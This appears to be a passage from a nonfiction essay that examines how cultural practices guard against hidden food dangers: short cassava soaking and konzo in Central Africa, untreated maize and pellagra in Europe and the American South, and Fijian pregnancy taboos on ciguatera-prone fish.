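The outbreak in Bandundu had more to do with trade than with drought or war. In 1975 a new highway connected the region to Kinshasa, the capital, and traders began arriving in lorries to buy cassava. Balls of dried mash and well-soaked roots broke up on the journey, so the traders asked for cossettes, whole roots dried after soaking, and wanted them soaked for only two or three nights to keep them firm. Women who needed cash shortened the soak further. Of the fifty women Banea and colleagues interviewed, 58 per cent said they took shortcuts to sell more cassava, 28 per cent to save time and 23 per cent because of the traders' demands.

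By 1989 the soak that the women described as normal for food at home had shortened along with the practice, from four or five nights before the road to three. In 2013 the usual soak in another part of the province was two days.

When asked individually, 47 of the 50 women said they soaked roots for their own families for three nights. But group discussions revealed that during the dry season most families often ate the short-soaked roots they had meant to sell. Shorter soaking was shameful to admit because it was a sign of hunger and poverty, and because health workers had already linked it to konzo. Banea and colleagues suspect that an earlier investigation in Bandundu found no link between konzo and how the roots were processed because women had concealed what they did.

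The women knew that short soaking made people ill. They had frequently seen vertigo, vomiting and diarrhoea within hours of such a meal, and they accepted the risk when they needed money quickly. Hoffman's point about Amazonia, that people may trade some safety for time and food, describes Bandundu rather well. But in 1975 the women had no easy way to see that short soaking could also cause paralysis. They were still taking shortcuts after health staff had told them about it.

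An experiment in one of the affected villages shows how little people's senses could have helped them find a safe shortcut. In September 1990 two local women processed the most bitter variety in three different ways, and the researchers measured the cyanide left in the flour. Whole roots soaked for one night and dried for four days gave 115 milligrams per kilogram. Roots soaked for one night, pounded into small pieces and dried for an afternoon gave 26. With a second night of soaking, the flour from the small pieces held 185 milligrams, seven times as much, although one would expect the extra soaking to make it safer.

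Banea and colleagues attribute the reversal to moisture. Pounding starts the breakdown of linamarin, but the breakdown stops when the pulp gets too dry. Pieces from the softer, two-night roots dried quickly, so most of the linamarin remained. A woman who compared the methods by how long they took would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The paper's advice for Bandundu is "Stick to grandmother's methods." The old procedure, with its long soak, did not depend on getting such details right.

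Bas-Zaire had sold cassava to Kinshasa for decades, and the researchers found no shortcuts there despite looking hard for them. All twenty women they interviewed soaked roots for at least four nights, and nearly all named a minimum number of days as a test of readiness. Women in Bandundu looked for floating roots, bubbles and softness, and none mentioned a minimum number of days.

The rule alone may not explain why people in Bas-Zaire were protected. A fixed number of nights does keep an impatient cook from deciding too early that the roots look done, but the region was also less poor, had better roads and grew a wider range of crops. Its staple, chikwangue, can't be made from hard roots, so a woman who cut the soak short would have spoiled the meal. As with the sour bread of the Tukanoans, preparing the food to have the quality people expected also protected them from a harm they didn't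 notice.

### Neighbours who ate fish

Cassava processing only partly explains konzo. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (Banea, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) brings together three earlier comparisons from Mozambique, the Congo and Tanzania. In each, people of the same ethnic group as the victims, living only about five kilometres away, had almost no konzo. The Mozambican neighbours lived by the sea and the Tanzanian ones by Lake Victoria, so they had fish. Those in the Congo lived in towns or in the forest, where they could get game.

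Diet is the natural explanation, since the neighbours presumably shared much of their cooking tradition. But a family with fish to eat or sell eats less cassava and is under less pressure to rush its preparation, which could also explain the difference.

Idjwi helps to separate these possibilities. The island has fertile soil and fish from the lake, and no reported cases of konzo. Yet Baguma and colleagues found signs of cyanide exposure in 63 per cent of the schoolchildren they tested there, compared with 50 per cent of healthy children in Burhinyi, a mainland district where konzo occurs. (Their cut-off was 100 micromoles of thiocyanate per litre of urine, far below the 350 that other konzo researchers use to mark danger.) The konzo patients were much worse nourished, with nine of the eleven malnourished compared with 30 per cent of the healthy children in Burhinyi.

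Eleven patients is a small sample, and paralysis may itself have left some of them worse fed. The study also leaves a puzzle, because healthy children on Idjwi were hardly better nourished than those in Burhinyi. The island largely escaped the region's wars, so perhaps its people never went through the few months of severe hardship that turn exposure into disease.

Banea and colleagues tried to put the two factors into one equation. They took the percentage of children with dangerous levels of thiocyanate (T) and a malnutrition score for households with konzo (M), and fitted the percentage of people with konzo (K) in six villages:

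K = 0.06 T + 0.035 M

For the village of Mangungu, T was 31 and M was 53, so the equation gives 3.7 per cent; the actual figure was 3.2. For Mutombo it gives 5.3 per cent, but the actual figure was 2.0. The researchers attribute this error to Mutombo's health centre and clean water. The error is large for a model with two fitted numbers and six villages, and when Mutombo is included, the predicted and actual figures hardly correlate. Because the equation adds the terms, it also implies that malnutrition alone could cause konzo, which the researchers rule out. The five-kilometre comparisons are better evidence that diet matters, and they make it more likely that fish helps to protect cassava eaters in Amazonia too.

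### What farmers say about bitterness

African farmers commonly judge how poisonous a cassava root is by its taste. For *Farmers’ perceptions on the causes of cassava root bitterness*, Imakumbili, Semu and colleagues (2019) interviewed 120 farmers in eight konzo-affected villages in Mtwara, a dry region of southern Tanzania. Over 90 per cent planted bitter varieties, knowing that some were very toxic. They gave much the same reasons as growers in Amazonia, and added that thieves leave bitter roots alone.

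Every farmer said that bitterness depended on the variety. Far fewer mentioned anything that could make the same variety more bitter in one field or year than in another. Soil came up in 14.2 per cent of interviews, the age of the plant in 7.5 per cent and the season in 4.2 per cent, or five farmers. The last figure is surprisingly low, because researchers regard lack of water as the main reason cyanogens rise. Other farmers may have known about the season's effect without mentioning it, and families in an earlier epidemic did complain that their roots were more bitter than normal. But seven of the eight varieties that the five farmers said changed with the season were sweet, perhaps because extra bitterness is harder to notice in a root that is always bitter.

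The farmers also believed that flour from young plants of the bitter varieties was toxic even after their most thorough processing, and they usually left those plants in the ground for two to three years. Measurements of one bitter variety do show lower cyanogen levels in flour from older plants. If the belief is right, the returning families in Mozambique lost two protections in 1993 by harvesting early and drying the roots for only a few hours.

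### Teaching a new step

Since konzo became better understood, health workers have tried to add a step to the preparation of cassava flour. In the wetting method, a cook mixes the flour with water, spreads it in a layer no more than a centimetre thick, and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The remaining cyanogens break down and hydrogen cyanide escapes into the air. She then makes porridge as usual. The method also removes the bitter taste, so it has an immediate benefit.

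Two projects taught the method in similar ways but got different results. Banea and colleagues worked in six villages in the Congo from September 2013 to July 2014, and Nhassico and colleagues worked in three Mozambican villages from September 2012 to August 2014. The table gives the share of schoolchildren with more than 350 micromoles of thiocyanate per litre of urine at the start and end of each project.

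| Village | People with konzo | Children at risk, start | Children at risk, end | Households using the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinkamba, Congo | 5.2% | 17% | 2% | 88% |
| Kipesi, Congo | 4.0% | 20% | 2% | 83% |
| Mangungu, Congo | 3.2% | 31% | 0% | 94% |
| Makiku, Congo | 2.8% | 28% | 0% | 74% |
| Kitati, Congo | 2.8% | 22% | 5% | 78% |
| Mutombo, Congo | 2.0% | 48% | 8% | 68% |
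| Cava, Mozambique | 2.9% | 52% | 17% | below 30–40% |
| Acordos de Lusaka, Mozambique | 0.74% | 10% | 0% | 30–40% |
| Mujocojo, Mozambique | 0.58% | 6% | 4% | 30–40% |

The Congolese villages had 29 new cases of konzo in 2013, their worst year on record, and none during the project. The project cost $75,000, or $16 a person. Neither study had comparison villages, so some of the improvement may reflect better harvests or an unusually bad starting year. That caution applies most to Mozambique, where cyanide in Mujocojo's flour fell by nearly half but the average thiocyanate level in children's urine hardly changed.

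Nhassico and colleagues attribute the difference in uptake to incentives. The Congolese villages had seen new cases every year since 2000. The Mozambican villages had received adequate rain since 2005 and had recorded five new cases in all, so women there had little reason to take on extra work. Among the Congolese villages, the three with the most konzo also had the highest rates of use, which fits this explanation.

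Cava is an exception, because it took up the method least even though nearly three in a hundred people there had konzo, an epidemic had struck as recently as 2005, and more than half its children were at risk. Nhassico and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in carrying out the project, and fewer women in Cava received training. Supervision may matter more generally. In the Congo, the researchers had chosen villages with capable leaders, a team visited every month, and village committees checked that each household wet its flour daily. The Mozambican teams came less often. Visible cases probably make people more willing to protect themselves, but the trials do not show how much of the gap this explains.

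Low uptake in a rainy year is not necessarily a mistake either. Konzo takes weeks of exposure, and in a drought, bitter roots and sick relatives are warning signs. A woman who knows the method could skip it in good years and start when those signs appear, much as villagers already turn to heap fermentation. But Mozambique's large epidemics came eleven or twelve years apart, so a method that few households use could be forgotten before anyone needs it.

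Women in Kay Kalenge, a Congolese village that learned the flour-wetting method in 2010, were still using it five years later, and it had spread by word of mouth to three neighbouring villages.

### Whether markets wear away local knowledge

Bandundu looks like a familiar case of markets and contact with the wider world eroding local knowledge. *The Adaptive Nature of Culture* (Reyes-García, Guèze and colleagues, 2016) describes one way this could happen. The researchers spent eighteen months in villages of the Tsimane' in Bolivia, the Baka in the Congo Basin and the Punan in Borneo, and compared what adults knew about game and medicinal plants with how they fared. Knowledge was related to hunting returns and self-reported health. The researchers also hypothesised that people more involved in the market and the national society would benefit less from this knowledge, because they spend less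 time getting wild food and may drift away from customary norms. On that view, people let knowledge go because they have less use for it.

Women in Bandundu still knew how to soak roots properly, and still suffered when they didn't. But the road gave them a reason to soak the roots for less time, because each extra night in the pond delayed a sale. Teaching people to soak roots does little about that, since they already know how.

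The same study found that adults who knew more were no better nourished than others. Reyes-García and colleagues think this is because successful hunters share their catch. If so, a young person looking for someone to imitate could not identify the most knowledgeable adults by how well fed they were.

Markets can also support a careful practice. Cossettes from Bas-Zaire fetched a higher price in Kinshasa than those from Bandundu, and by 1989 some traders were refusing roots soaked for only one or two nights. The traders were judging quality, but this also favoured safer roots. City buyers had already been fairly safe. Banea and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining poison disappears as cossettes dry further during storage and transport, which would mean that the families who shortened the soaking bore most of the harm.

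Trade can shift the harm from the producer to the buyer. Pulse Uganda's *Several hospitalised after eating ‘poisonous’ cassava in Kibuku* reported that, for more than a month, people in eastern Uganda had been falling ill after eating cassava that vendors sold from trucks. Investigators had not confirmed the cause. Someone who buys from a truck cannot know how old the plants were or how dry the season had been, and has to judge the root by its taste and by how they feel after eating it.

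## Maize and pellagra: a crop that travelled without its preparation

The women of Bandundu knew how to make cassava safe, but the Europeans who took up maize after Columbus's voyages had no such knowledge about their new crop. In Mesoamerica and much of North America, cooks heated and soaked maize with lime or wood ash before eating it, a step Europeans did not adopt. Over the following centuries, a disease called pellagra appeared among people who lived mainly on maize, first in southern Europe and later in the American South.

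Pellagra comes from a lack of niacin, or vitamin B3. It inflames skin exposed to the sun, causes diarrhoea and dementia, and without treatment can kill in about five years.

### What lime does to the grain

The lime is calcium hydroxide, which people make by burning limestone or seashells and adding water. *Processing of whole maize*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes how rural Mexican cooks use it. They put one part maize in two parts of a roughly 1 per cent lime solution, heat it at 80°C for 20 to 45 minutes and leave it overnight. The next day they wash the kernels two or three times to remove the skins and excess lime, then grind them into dough for tortillas. Johnson and Marston's *The experimental identification of nixtamalized maize through starch spherulites* (2019) reports that cooks further north mostly used lye strained from wood ash, and ate the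 maize as hominy stew and porridge. The general name for the process, nixtamalization, comes from Nahuatl, the Aztec language.

Maize contains niacin, but mostly bound to larger molecules that people cannot easily digest. *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1* puts the usable share of this bound niacin in cereals at about 25 to 30 per cent. *The availability of bound nicotinic acid to the rat* (Carpenter, Kodicek and Wilson, 1960) explains that the bound form is fairly stable in weak acid but breaks down readily in weak alkali. (Nicotinic acid is a form of niacin.) Maize treated with alkaline lime-water can therefore cure rats that are short of the vitamin. The amount that alkali frees varies widely, and *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites a range of 8 to 65 per cent of the total.

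The body can also make niacin from the amino acid tryptophan, but maize contains little tryptophan. A poor diet causes pellagra only if it lacks both niacin and tryptophan, according to *Tryptophan Metabolism*. So people who eat enough beans, milk or meat with their maize can stay healthy without treating it with lime.

Researchers have disagreed about whether lime helps mainly by releasing niacin or by improving the balance of amino acids. *Extrusion and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* reports that boiling and digestive enzymes can also release niacin from raw maize, and cites a conclusion that the amino acid effect matters more. In tests that FAO describes, maize lost 8 per cent of its tryptophan with 0.2 per cent lime and over 25 per cent with 1 per cent lime, so the balance can improve only if other amino acids change more or become easier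 to use. More lime is therefore not always better, but on either explanation the protection comes from treating the maize with lime.

### Doctors suspected maize long before they understood why

The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal wrote the earliest description of pellagra, published in the 1760s. The disease later appeared in Italy, France, Romania and Turkey. In 1810 an Italian doctor, Giovanni Battista Marzari, proposed that a maize diet lacked something people needed. He was right but could not say what was missing, and many doctors preferred the theory that spoiled maize contained a poison. This was a sensible guess, since poor people often ate badly stored grain, but the remedy it suggested was fresher maize, which has the same bound niacin.

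The theory still guided treatment in 1902, when a poor Georgia farmer consulted an Atlanta doctor, H. F. Harris. According to American Heritage's *Forgotten Plague*, the farmer had fallen ill every year for 15 years. Symptoms began in early February, his weight fell below 100 pounds by May or June, he broke out in blisters, and he recovered by the end of summer. Harris told him to move to a cooler climate and avoid rotten corn.

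This seasonal pattern would have made the cause hard for the farmer to find. He got better every summer, presumably while still eating maize. If his diet was worst in winter, when fresh food was scarce, his skin would have blistered in the spring sun after several months of deficiency, and the sun or the heat would have looked like the cause.

Within a decade, pellagra was epidemic across the South. South Carolina alone had reported 30,000 cases by 1912, according to Discover. That was about 2 per cent of the state's population. A widely repeated estimate for the whole country is three million cases and 100,000 deaths between 1906 and 1940. Some of the early rise in reported cases came from doctors learning to recognise the disease. Hektoen International describes how Dr. Babcock, who ran South Carolina's insane asylum, went to Italy in 1908 and confirmed that his patients had the disease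 Italians knew well. Many more American doctors then began to identify it correctly.

Others thought pellagra was an infection, because it clustered in households, orphanages and asylums. Joseph Goldberger, whom the Surgeon General put in charge of the federal studies in 1914, noticed that asylum staff did not catch it from their patients. He improved the food at two Mississippi orphanages, and pellagra almost disappeared from them. In 1915 he put eleven volunteers at a Mississippi prison farm on a poor diet of mostly maize products and other starches. After about five months, six had developed the disease. He and his colleagues then injected themselves with patients' blood and swallowed capsules of patients' scabs and excrement, and none of them got pellagra.

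The missing substance took another two decades to identify. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* describes how Conrad Elvehjem's team reduced 400 grams of liver to 2.5 grams of powder that cured black tongue, the equivalent disease in dogs. They then purified the powder further and identified the active substance as niacin.

In the prison experiment, pellagra took five months to appear, much less than the years or decades in Henrich's argument about cassava and closer to the weeks that lead to konzo. Solomon Katz, in *Cuisine, Evolution of*, writes that niacin deficiency develops so slowly that a population may never evolve the right way of cooking, and gives Europe as his example. But an observant person might connect a spring illness with a winter diet. European doctors did connect pellagra with maize, but they couldn't easily see that cooking the same grain differently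 would have prevented it.

### Cotton fields and maize mills

The American South is a stranger case than Italy because the protective method was already in use there. Native peoples had long made hominy with wood-ash lye, and settlers adopted the dish. But settlers also ate a lot of bread and mush made from untreated cornmeal, and poor families ate little else besides salt pork and molasses.

Clay, Schmick and Troesken (2017) argue in *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* that cotton made the Southern diet worse by taking land from food crops. They tested this using the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton and reached different counties at different times. After it arrived in a county, farmers there grew less cotton and more food, and pellagra fell compared with counties it had not yet reached. This is good evidence that a narrow diet mattered, because the beetle did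 not change how people cooked maize.

Industrial milling probably made things worse. Around 1900, large mills began removing the germ, the oily part of the kernel, so that cornmeal would keep longer. FAO's *Chemical changes* reports that this kind of milling lowers niacin content and protein quality. In one test, arepa flour, a South American product milled this way, had a protein score of 0.33, compared with 0.74 for whole maize. A family that switched from locally ground whole meal to the large mills' cornmeal would have lost nutrients without changing its recipes. The weevil study does not show how much of the epidemic was due to milling.

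### Why heavy maize eaters used alkali

In 1974 Katz, Hediger and Valleroy compared traditional societies in the Americas by how much maize they grew and ate and whether they processed it with alkali. Katz later called the result a "one-to-one relationship", meaning that every society that both grew and ate a lot of maize used alkali. Societies that depended less on maize often did not use alkali.

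South America was the large exception to alkali cooking. People there grew maize widely but seldom treated it. Bradley (2019), in *Innovative use of alkalis in the ancient Americas*, explains that maize was less of a staple there. People drank much of it as beer and also had potatoes, quinoa, cassava and, on the coast, fish. They had lime, which coca chewers in the Andes were making about 8,000 years ago because it releases the stimulant in the leaves. A chewer can feel that effect within minutes, unlike the release of niacin from treated maize.

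The pattern fits the idea that the danger of pellagra somehow taught people to use alkali, but lime also has advantages that a cook notices the same day. According to FAO, it most obviously makes the skins come off easily. It also changes the flavour and aroma, and slows souring, so the food keeps longer. Johnson and Marston add that it makes the maize more pliable, and so easier to shape into tortillas. As with the sour taste of Tukanoan bread, people could value these effects without knowing about the protection.

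Cooks in Guatemala use less lime for freshly harvested maize and more for old, dry grain, which supports this explanation. The adjustment makes sense for softening kernels, but there is no reason to think it tracks how much niacin the eater needs.

Convenience can also explain much of the correlation. Making tortillas the traditional way takes 14 or 15 hours, mostly cooking and soaking, and someone has to make the lime or save the ash. Alkali softens the kernels, which helps a household that grinds maize by hand every day more than one that boils a few ears in season. So heavy maize eaters would be the most likely to use alkali even if pellagra did not exist. Beer makers would have less use for it, since they don't need a dough that holds together.

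Societies also copy their neighbours, so the comparison contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. If people invented alkali cooking once or twice and it spread along with maize, dozens of societies would show the same pattern because of that shared history.

Pellagra could still have strengthened the pattern without anyone understanding it. Groups that came to depend on untreated maize would have suffered, and some would have shrunk or gone back to a more varied diet, leaving alkali users overrepresented among the heavy maize eaters. Something like this happened in Europe, where, according to Katz, people gradually ate less maize because of pellagra.

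Pellagra has been rare in Mesoamerica, and treating maize with lime probably provided much of the protection. Beans may also have helped, since they supply tryptophan, but in surveys from 1969, children under six in Central America ate on average only 7 to 27 grams of them a day, while maize provided about 58 per cent of the calories in rural Guatemala. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, people who live mostly on maize that hasn't been treated with lime still get the disease.

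Archaeology can help establish whether people depended on maize before they began cooking it with alkali. In *Early isotopic evidence for maize as a staple grain in the Americas*, Kennett, Prufer and Culleton analysed 52 skeletons from Belize. Between 4,700 and 4,000 years ago, some people got about 30 per cent of their diet from maize, and it was a staple after that. The earliest evidence of alkali cooking, from the south coast of Guatemala, dates from 1500 to 1200 BCE, at least 500 years later. If the gap is real, people relied on maize for many generations before they began treating it. But this evidence of alkali cooking consists of grinding stones that archaeologists think people used for cooked maize, and cooks may have been using lime or ash long before.

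Johnson and Marston may have found a better test. They soaked maize in lime-water for 14 hours, cooked it for seven hours at about 85°C, and found distinctive round starch structures, which they did not expect other ways of cooking to produce. Archaeologists could look for these structures on old pots and compare the pots' dates with evidence of diet from skeletons at the same site. If people were using alkali before maize became a staple, pellagra cannot have prompted the practice. If they began centuries afterwards, pellagra may have played a part, but the reason could also have been a new dish or a better pot.

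On present evidence, the everyday benefits best explain why cooks started and kept using alkali. Protection from pellagra more plausibly explains how societies that used it could keep eating so much maize.

### What Europeans left behind

Europeans had some chance to learn the method. In the sixteenth century the Spanish missionary Bernardino de Sahagún recorded it in his account of Aztec life, and another manuscript, the Codex Mendoza, shows a woman teaching her daughter to grind the treated maize. But farmers could grow maize from seed without learning how to prepare it. To learn that, they needed a cook to teach them, or at least a reason to follow the instructions, and nobody at the time knew the most important reason, which was that the treatment prevented pellagra.

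Europeans also had little need for the everyday benefits of treating maize with lime. They already had mills that could grind hard grain and were used to eating porridge, so they could treat maize as one more cereal. The skins can also be removed without lime. To make ogi, a West African porridge, cooks steep maize in plain water for one to three days, grind it and sieve out the bran. This does much the same job in the kitchen as lime, but without the alkali that frees the niacin.

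Europeans adopted maize without the step of treating it, which looked like a matter of local taste, unlike the learner who copied every feature of his uncle's bow. Later selection could not easily correct the mistake, because the families harmed by pellagra had no neighbours who treated their maize and stayed well, and so had no better recipe to copy. The families who escaped pellagra could afford other food, so imitating them took money.

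The South finally overcame pellagra without returning to lime or ash, and cooks could go on making cornbread as they always had. Clay and colleagues credit better medical knowledge and, after 1937, state laws that required millers to add niacin to flour and meal.

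## Food taboos in pregnancy and breastfeeding

Pellagra struck the people who ate untreated maize, but food that harms a pregnant or breastfeeding woman can also harm her child, and the child's illness may be much harder to trace to the meal. Many societies restrict what these women eat. Some of the restrictions are taboos, meaning prohibitions that people learn from one another and that bring disapproval or supernatural punishment on anyone who breaks them. On Yasawa, an island in north-western Fiji, women avoid several kinds of large sea animals while pregnant or nursing, including the fish most likely to carry the poison ciguatoxin.

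### What ciguatera does to mothers and children

Ciguatoxins come from microscopic organisms that live on seaweed and debris around coral reefs. Small fish swallow the organisms while grazing, larger fish eat the small ones, and the toxins build up, often reaching their highest levels in big predators such as barracuda, grouper and moray eel. *Algal-dromes*, a 2026 review of illnesses from toxic algae, estimates that about 50,000 cases of ciguatera poisoning occur each year, few of them fatal.

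According to *Current Trends and New Challenges in Marine Phycotoxins*, the poison that causes ciguatera has no taste or smell, a toxic fish looks like any other, and neither cooking nor freezing makes it safe. Lewis, in *Epidemiology and Impact of Ciguatera in the Pacific*, traces records of the illness in the Pacific back to sailors on a Spanish expedition to Vanuatu in 1606, and says that where and when it occurs is often unpredictable.

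People who eat a toxic fish learn it from their symptoms. *Human Poisoning from Marine Toxins* reports that vomiting and diarrhoea start between half an hour and 12 hours after the meal, and nerve symptoms usually appear within two days. One distinctive nerve symptom is that cold things seem to burn. Several people on Yasawa remembered cool bathwater burning their skin.

The evidence of harm to children is limited. *An Updated Review of Ciguatera Fish Poisoning* mentions only isolated reports of the poison passing from a mother to her fetus or nursing infant. *Risk Assessment of Shellfish Toxins* concludes that ciguatoxins appear to cross the placenta. One woman poisoned near term had a baby with a facial palsy and possibly a muscle disorder in the hands. Another, poisoned in her second trimester, was ill for eight weeks but had a healthy baby who developed normally for at least ten months.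 These cases are too few to show how often poisoning in pregnancy injures a child.

The cases suggest that some effects appear quickly. One woman in her second trimester felt her fetus move more within an hour of a meal of toxic fish. A breastfed baby whose mother had eaten toxic fish developed diarrhoea about ten hours after first nursing. A mother who was already ill might well connect such signs with the fish. Damage that appeared only at birth, months after she had recovered, would be much harder to explain.

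### What women on Yasawa avoid

Henrich and Henrich (2010) argue in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* that cultural evolution produced the Yasawan taboos. Joseph Henrich also made the argument about Tukanoan cassava. The Henrichs worked in three villages of 100 to 250 people, where yams and cassava provide most of the calories and reef fish most of the protein. Their team asked mothers about 17 foods, including toxic sea animals and ordinary items such as fruit. Seventy women answered about pregnancy and 61 about breastfeeding.

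Over 87 per cent of the women said that rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle were taboo in pregnancy. Researchers have linked all five to poisoning, though the evidence on sharks and turtles is less clear. Between 13 and 37 per cent of women avoided octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eel, land meat and spices. Fewer than 5 per cent avoided any of the other seven foods.

The taboos loosen during breastfeeding. The share of women who avoid shark falls from 87 per cent in pregnancy to 52 per cent, and the share who avoid turtle from 90 to 30 per cent. Henrich and Henrich suggest that nursing mothers need more food and that these two animals are the least toxic of the five, so the benefit of avoiding them no longer outweighs the loss of food. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

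The taboos deprive women of food they would otherwise eat. Henrich and Henrich, in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, calculate that taboo species make up 17.3 per cent of the weight of the fish that local men spear. This figure excludes sharks and barracuda, which the men catch by other means. People eat all these species at other times and prize moray eel and turtle. But most fish are not taboo. When the women listed forbidden foods from memory, none named any of the seven fish that the men spear most often.

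If five strong taboos were assigned at random among the 17 foods, the chance of getting exactly these five would be 1 in 6,188. That figure overstates how impressive the match is, because the women did not have to learn each taboo separately. In 80 per cent of their lists from memory, they used one or both of two broad categories. One was *ika gaga*, or poison fish, which mainly covers moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper. The other was fish big enough to need slicing with a bush knife, which generally includes sharks and turtles. Two simple rules are therefore enough to produce all five taboos, and because the toxin tends to build up in large predators, size is a reasonable guide to danger.

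The rule about size is also fairly old. In the early 1930s, an ethnographer at the opposite end of Fiji recorded a pregnancy taboo on "fish that must be sliced", in almost the same words, and mentioned turtles and moray eels.

### Whether the taboos reduce poisoning

Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women about 269 pregnancies and about every time they could remember getting fish poisoning. The last column of the table compares the poisoning rate in each period with the rate when the women were neither pregnant nor nursing.

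| Period | Chance of poisoning in a year | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% | – |
| Whole pregnancy | 4.3% | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives the reductions as 30 per cent in pregnancy and 60 per cent in breastfeeding. The 30 per cent figure fits the last 28 weeks better than the whole pregnancy. Those weeks are a fairer test of the taboos, because in the first three months many women with pregnancy sickness find the smell of fish disgusting and avoid all fish.

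Henrich and Henrich concede that lower rates of poisoning do not prove that the taboos caused them, since other aspects of pregnancy and nursing may protect women. They could not compare women who kept the taboos with women who broke them, because nearly everyone kept them. They note that nursing mothers crave fish and need more calories, so one would expect more poisoning among them if nothing prevented it.

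The taboos are stricter in pregnancy, yet poisoning falls by only half as much as in breastfeeding, which is awkward for this argument. Of the 43 people who could remember which fish had last poisoned them, most blamed barracuda, red snapper, rock cod or moray eel. A woman who never ate those four while pregnant should have cut her risk by more than half. Perhaps women broke the taboos more often than they admitted. Henrich and Henrich's explanation is that pregnancy makes women more susceptible, so a dose too small to notice at other times makes them ill.

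Small numbers could also account for it. The 75 women had been pregnant for about 200 years in total. If the average rates apply to all of that time, they had about nine poisonings while pregnant, compared with 14 at the normal rate. For breastfeeding, the figures are roughly ten and 25. The reductions are statistically significant, but the women were recalling events from years earlier, and misdating two or three episodes would noticeably change the pregnancy result.

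Asking the women's husbands about their own poisonings would help show whether the taboos reduced the women's poisonings. If the men were also poisoned less often while their wives were pregnant, the household had probably changed its diet for some other reason. If the men were poisoned as often as before, the taboos would be a much more likely cause.

Yasawa's normal rate of 7 per cent, which would be 700 cases a year per 10,000 people, is high but believable. *Tectus niloticus (Tegulidae, Gastropod) as a Novel Vector of Ciguatera Poisoning* gives an average of 19 cases a year per 10,000 people in French Polynesia, but up to 1,700 on the worst-affected islands. The Yasawa figure also comes from interviews, which pick up mild cases that official statistics miss.

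### How women learn the taboos

When the researchers asked women how they had learned what to avoid, 77 per cent mentioned their mothers, 61 per cent their grandmothers and 37 per cent their mothers-in-law. Only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience, and all of those women had also learned from other people.

In two of the villages, Teci and Dalomo, women also learned from outside the family, with 31 per cent naming elders and 23 per cent naming *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" respected for their knowledge of medicine, birth and child care. When the researchers asked everyone over the age of seven in these villages who the wise women were, villagers named 61 people, but only three received more than 25 nominations, and one of them received 60. Older women and those with a reputation for knowing medicinal plants received more nominations, which looks like prestige bias.

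Henrich and Henrich argue that this mixture of teachers is what one would expect if the practice were near its equilibrium, meaning that most people already hold the best available set of taboos. In their model, a girl first learns from her family, who are nearby and have a stake in her children. She then looks to respected outsiders and changes her mind if they do something different and seem to be doing better. When a useful taboo is new, many families lack it, so many girls have to learn it from outsiders. Once nearly every family has it, a girl has little to correct. The few women who still check with an expert remove the small mistakes that would accumulate over generations if daughters learned only from their mothers.

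The interviews show that women learn the taboos from other people, some of whom have prestige. This fits the model, but populations can also settle on useless taboos, and a girl whose village had agreed on a pointless rule for centuries would also learn it mainly from her mother and occasionally from an elder. To show that this process selected the taboos for their benefits, one would also want to know whether the wise women's own children were healthier, but the researchers measured the women's reputation instead.

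In the third village, Bukama, nobody mentioned wise women and only 8 per cent mentioned elders, yet the taboos were the same as in the other two villages, except for octopus. Henrich and Henrich suspect that a luxury hotel explains why so few people mentioned wise women or elders. It opened in 1992 and employs about three-quarters of Bukama's adults, so people may now admire success in business more than traditional knowledge. If so, they predict, Bukama's taboos will drift away from the toxic species over the next few generations. This is a good test of their account, because if the taboos stay the same with nobody correcting them, the wise women were not needed to maintain them.

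### Why some women avoid octopus and freshwater eel

During pregnancy, 37 per cent of the women avoided octopus and 19 per cent avoided freshwater eel, though neither is a ciguatera risk. Henrich and Henrich explain these taboos as side effects of how people reason about animals.

Someone who learns a fact about one animal tends to extend it to similar ones. Of the animals the researchers asked about, Fijians judge moray eels the most similar to freshwater eels. A woman who knows that morays are taboo, but has heard conflicting advice about freshwater eels, may avoid both. If this is right, women who avoid freshwater eels should be less informed about the taboos in general. They did agree with the majority slightly less often on the other foods, 87 per cent of the time compared with 93 per cent for women who didn't avoid freshwater eels. The pattern was the same for porcupine fish, which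 resemble the more dangerous puffer fish. Women who avoided them agreed 84 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for those who didn't.

Octopus resembles nothing else on the list. When asked what kind of animal it is, 44 per cent of people said a fish, 39 per cent said a different sort of animal, and 15 per cent did not know. The researchers think people are suspicious of an animal that fits no category. They also think people adopt taboos on animal foods more readily than on plant foods, because meat has always carried more parasites and germs. This explanation is more speculative, since they showed that octopus is hard to classify but not that this is why women avoid it.

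The same habit of mind may have produced some of the useful taboos. Yasawans do not count sharks and turtles as poison fish, which Henrich and Henrich cite as evidence that the taboos go beyond what people know about poisoning. But someone who knew that several large fish were dangerous could have extended the taboo to other large sea animals, just as some women extend it from one eel to another. The evidence of danger is also weakest for sharks and turtles.

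### How much of the danger was hidden

Fifty-eight per cent of adults on Yasawa had suffered fish poisoning, and those who had were ill about twice on average. Acute symptoms lasted a week, and some people had milder ones for a month. Villagers had a name for the illness and knew which fish caused it. They therefore knew the danger to the person eating the fish, and only the harm to the child could have been hidden from them.

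When Henrich and Henrich asked mothers whether breaking a food taboo had ever harmed a fetus or baby, 68 per cent could describe a case or two. Henrich and Henrich give these accounts little weight, because many women told the same few stories with different details, and it was often unclear whether they had seen the cases themselves. The women had no stories about most of the taboo species. Henrich and Henrich argue that a woman who relied on such cases alone would not have avoided rock cod, shark or red snapper.

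But she would not need a story about a baby to be wary of rock cod or red snapper, because everyone knew that those fish poisoned adults. She could easily infer that a fish that can make a grown woman ill for a week might also harm her unborn or nursing child. She could accept the risk at other times, since most of these fish are harmless and some are delicious, but refuse it while pregnant or nursing. This would explain why women avoid the fish only during those periods, even if no one had noticed an effect on children.

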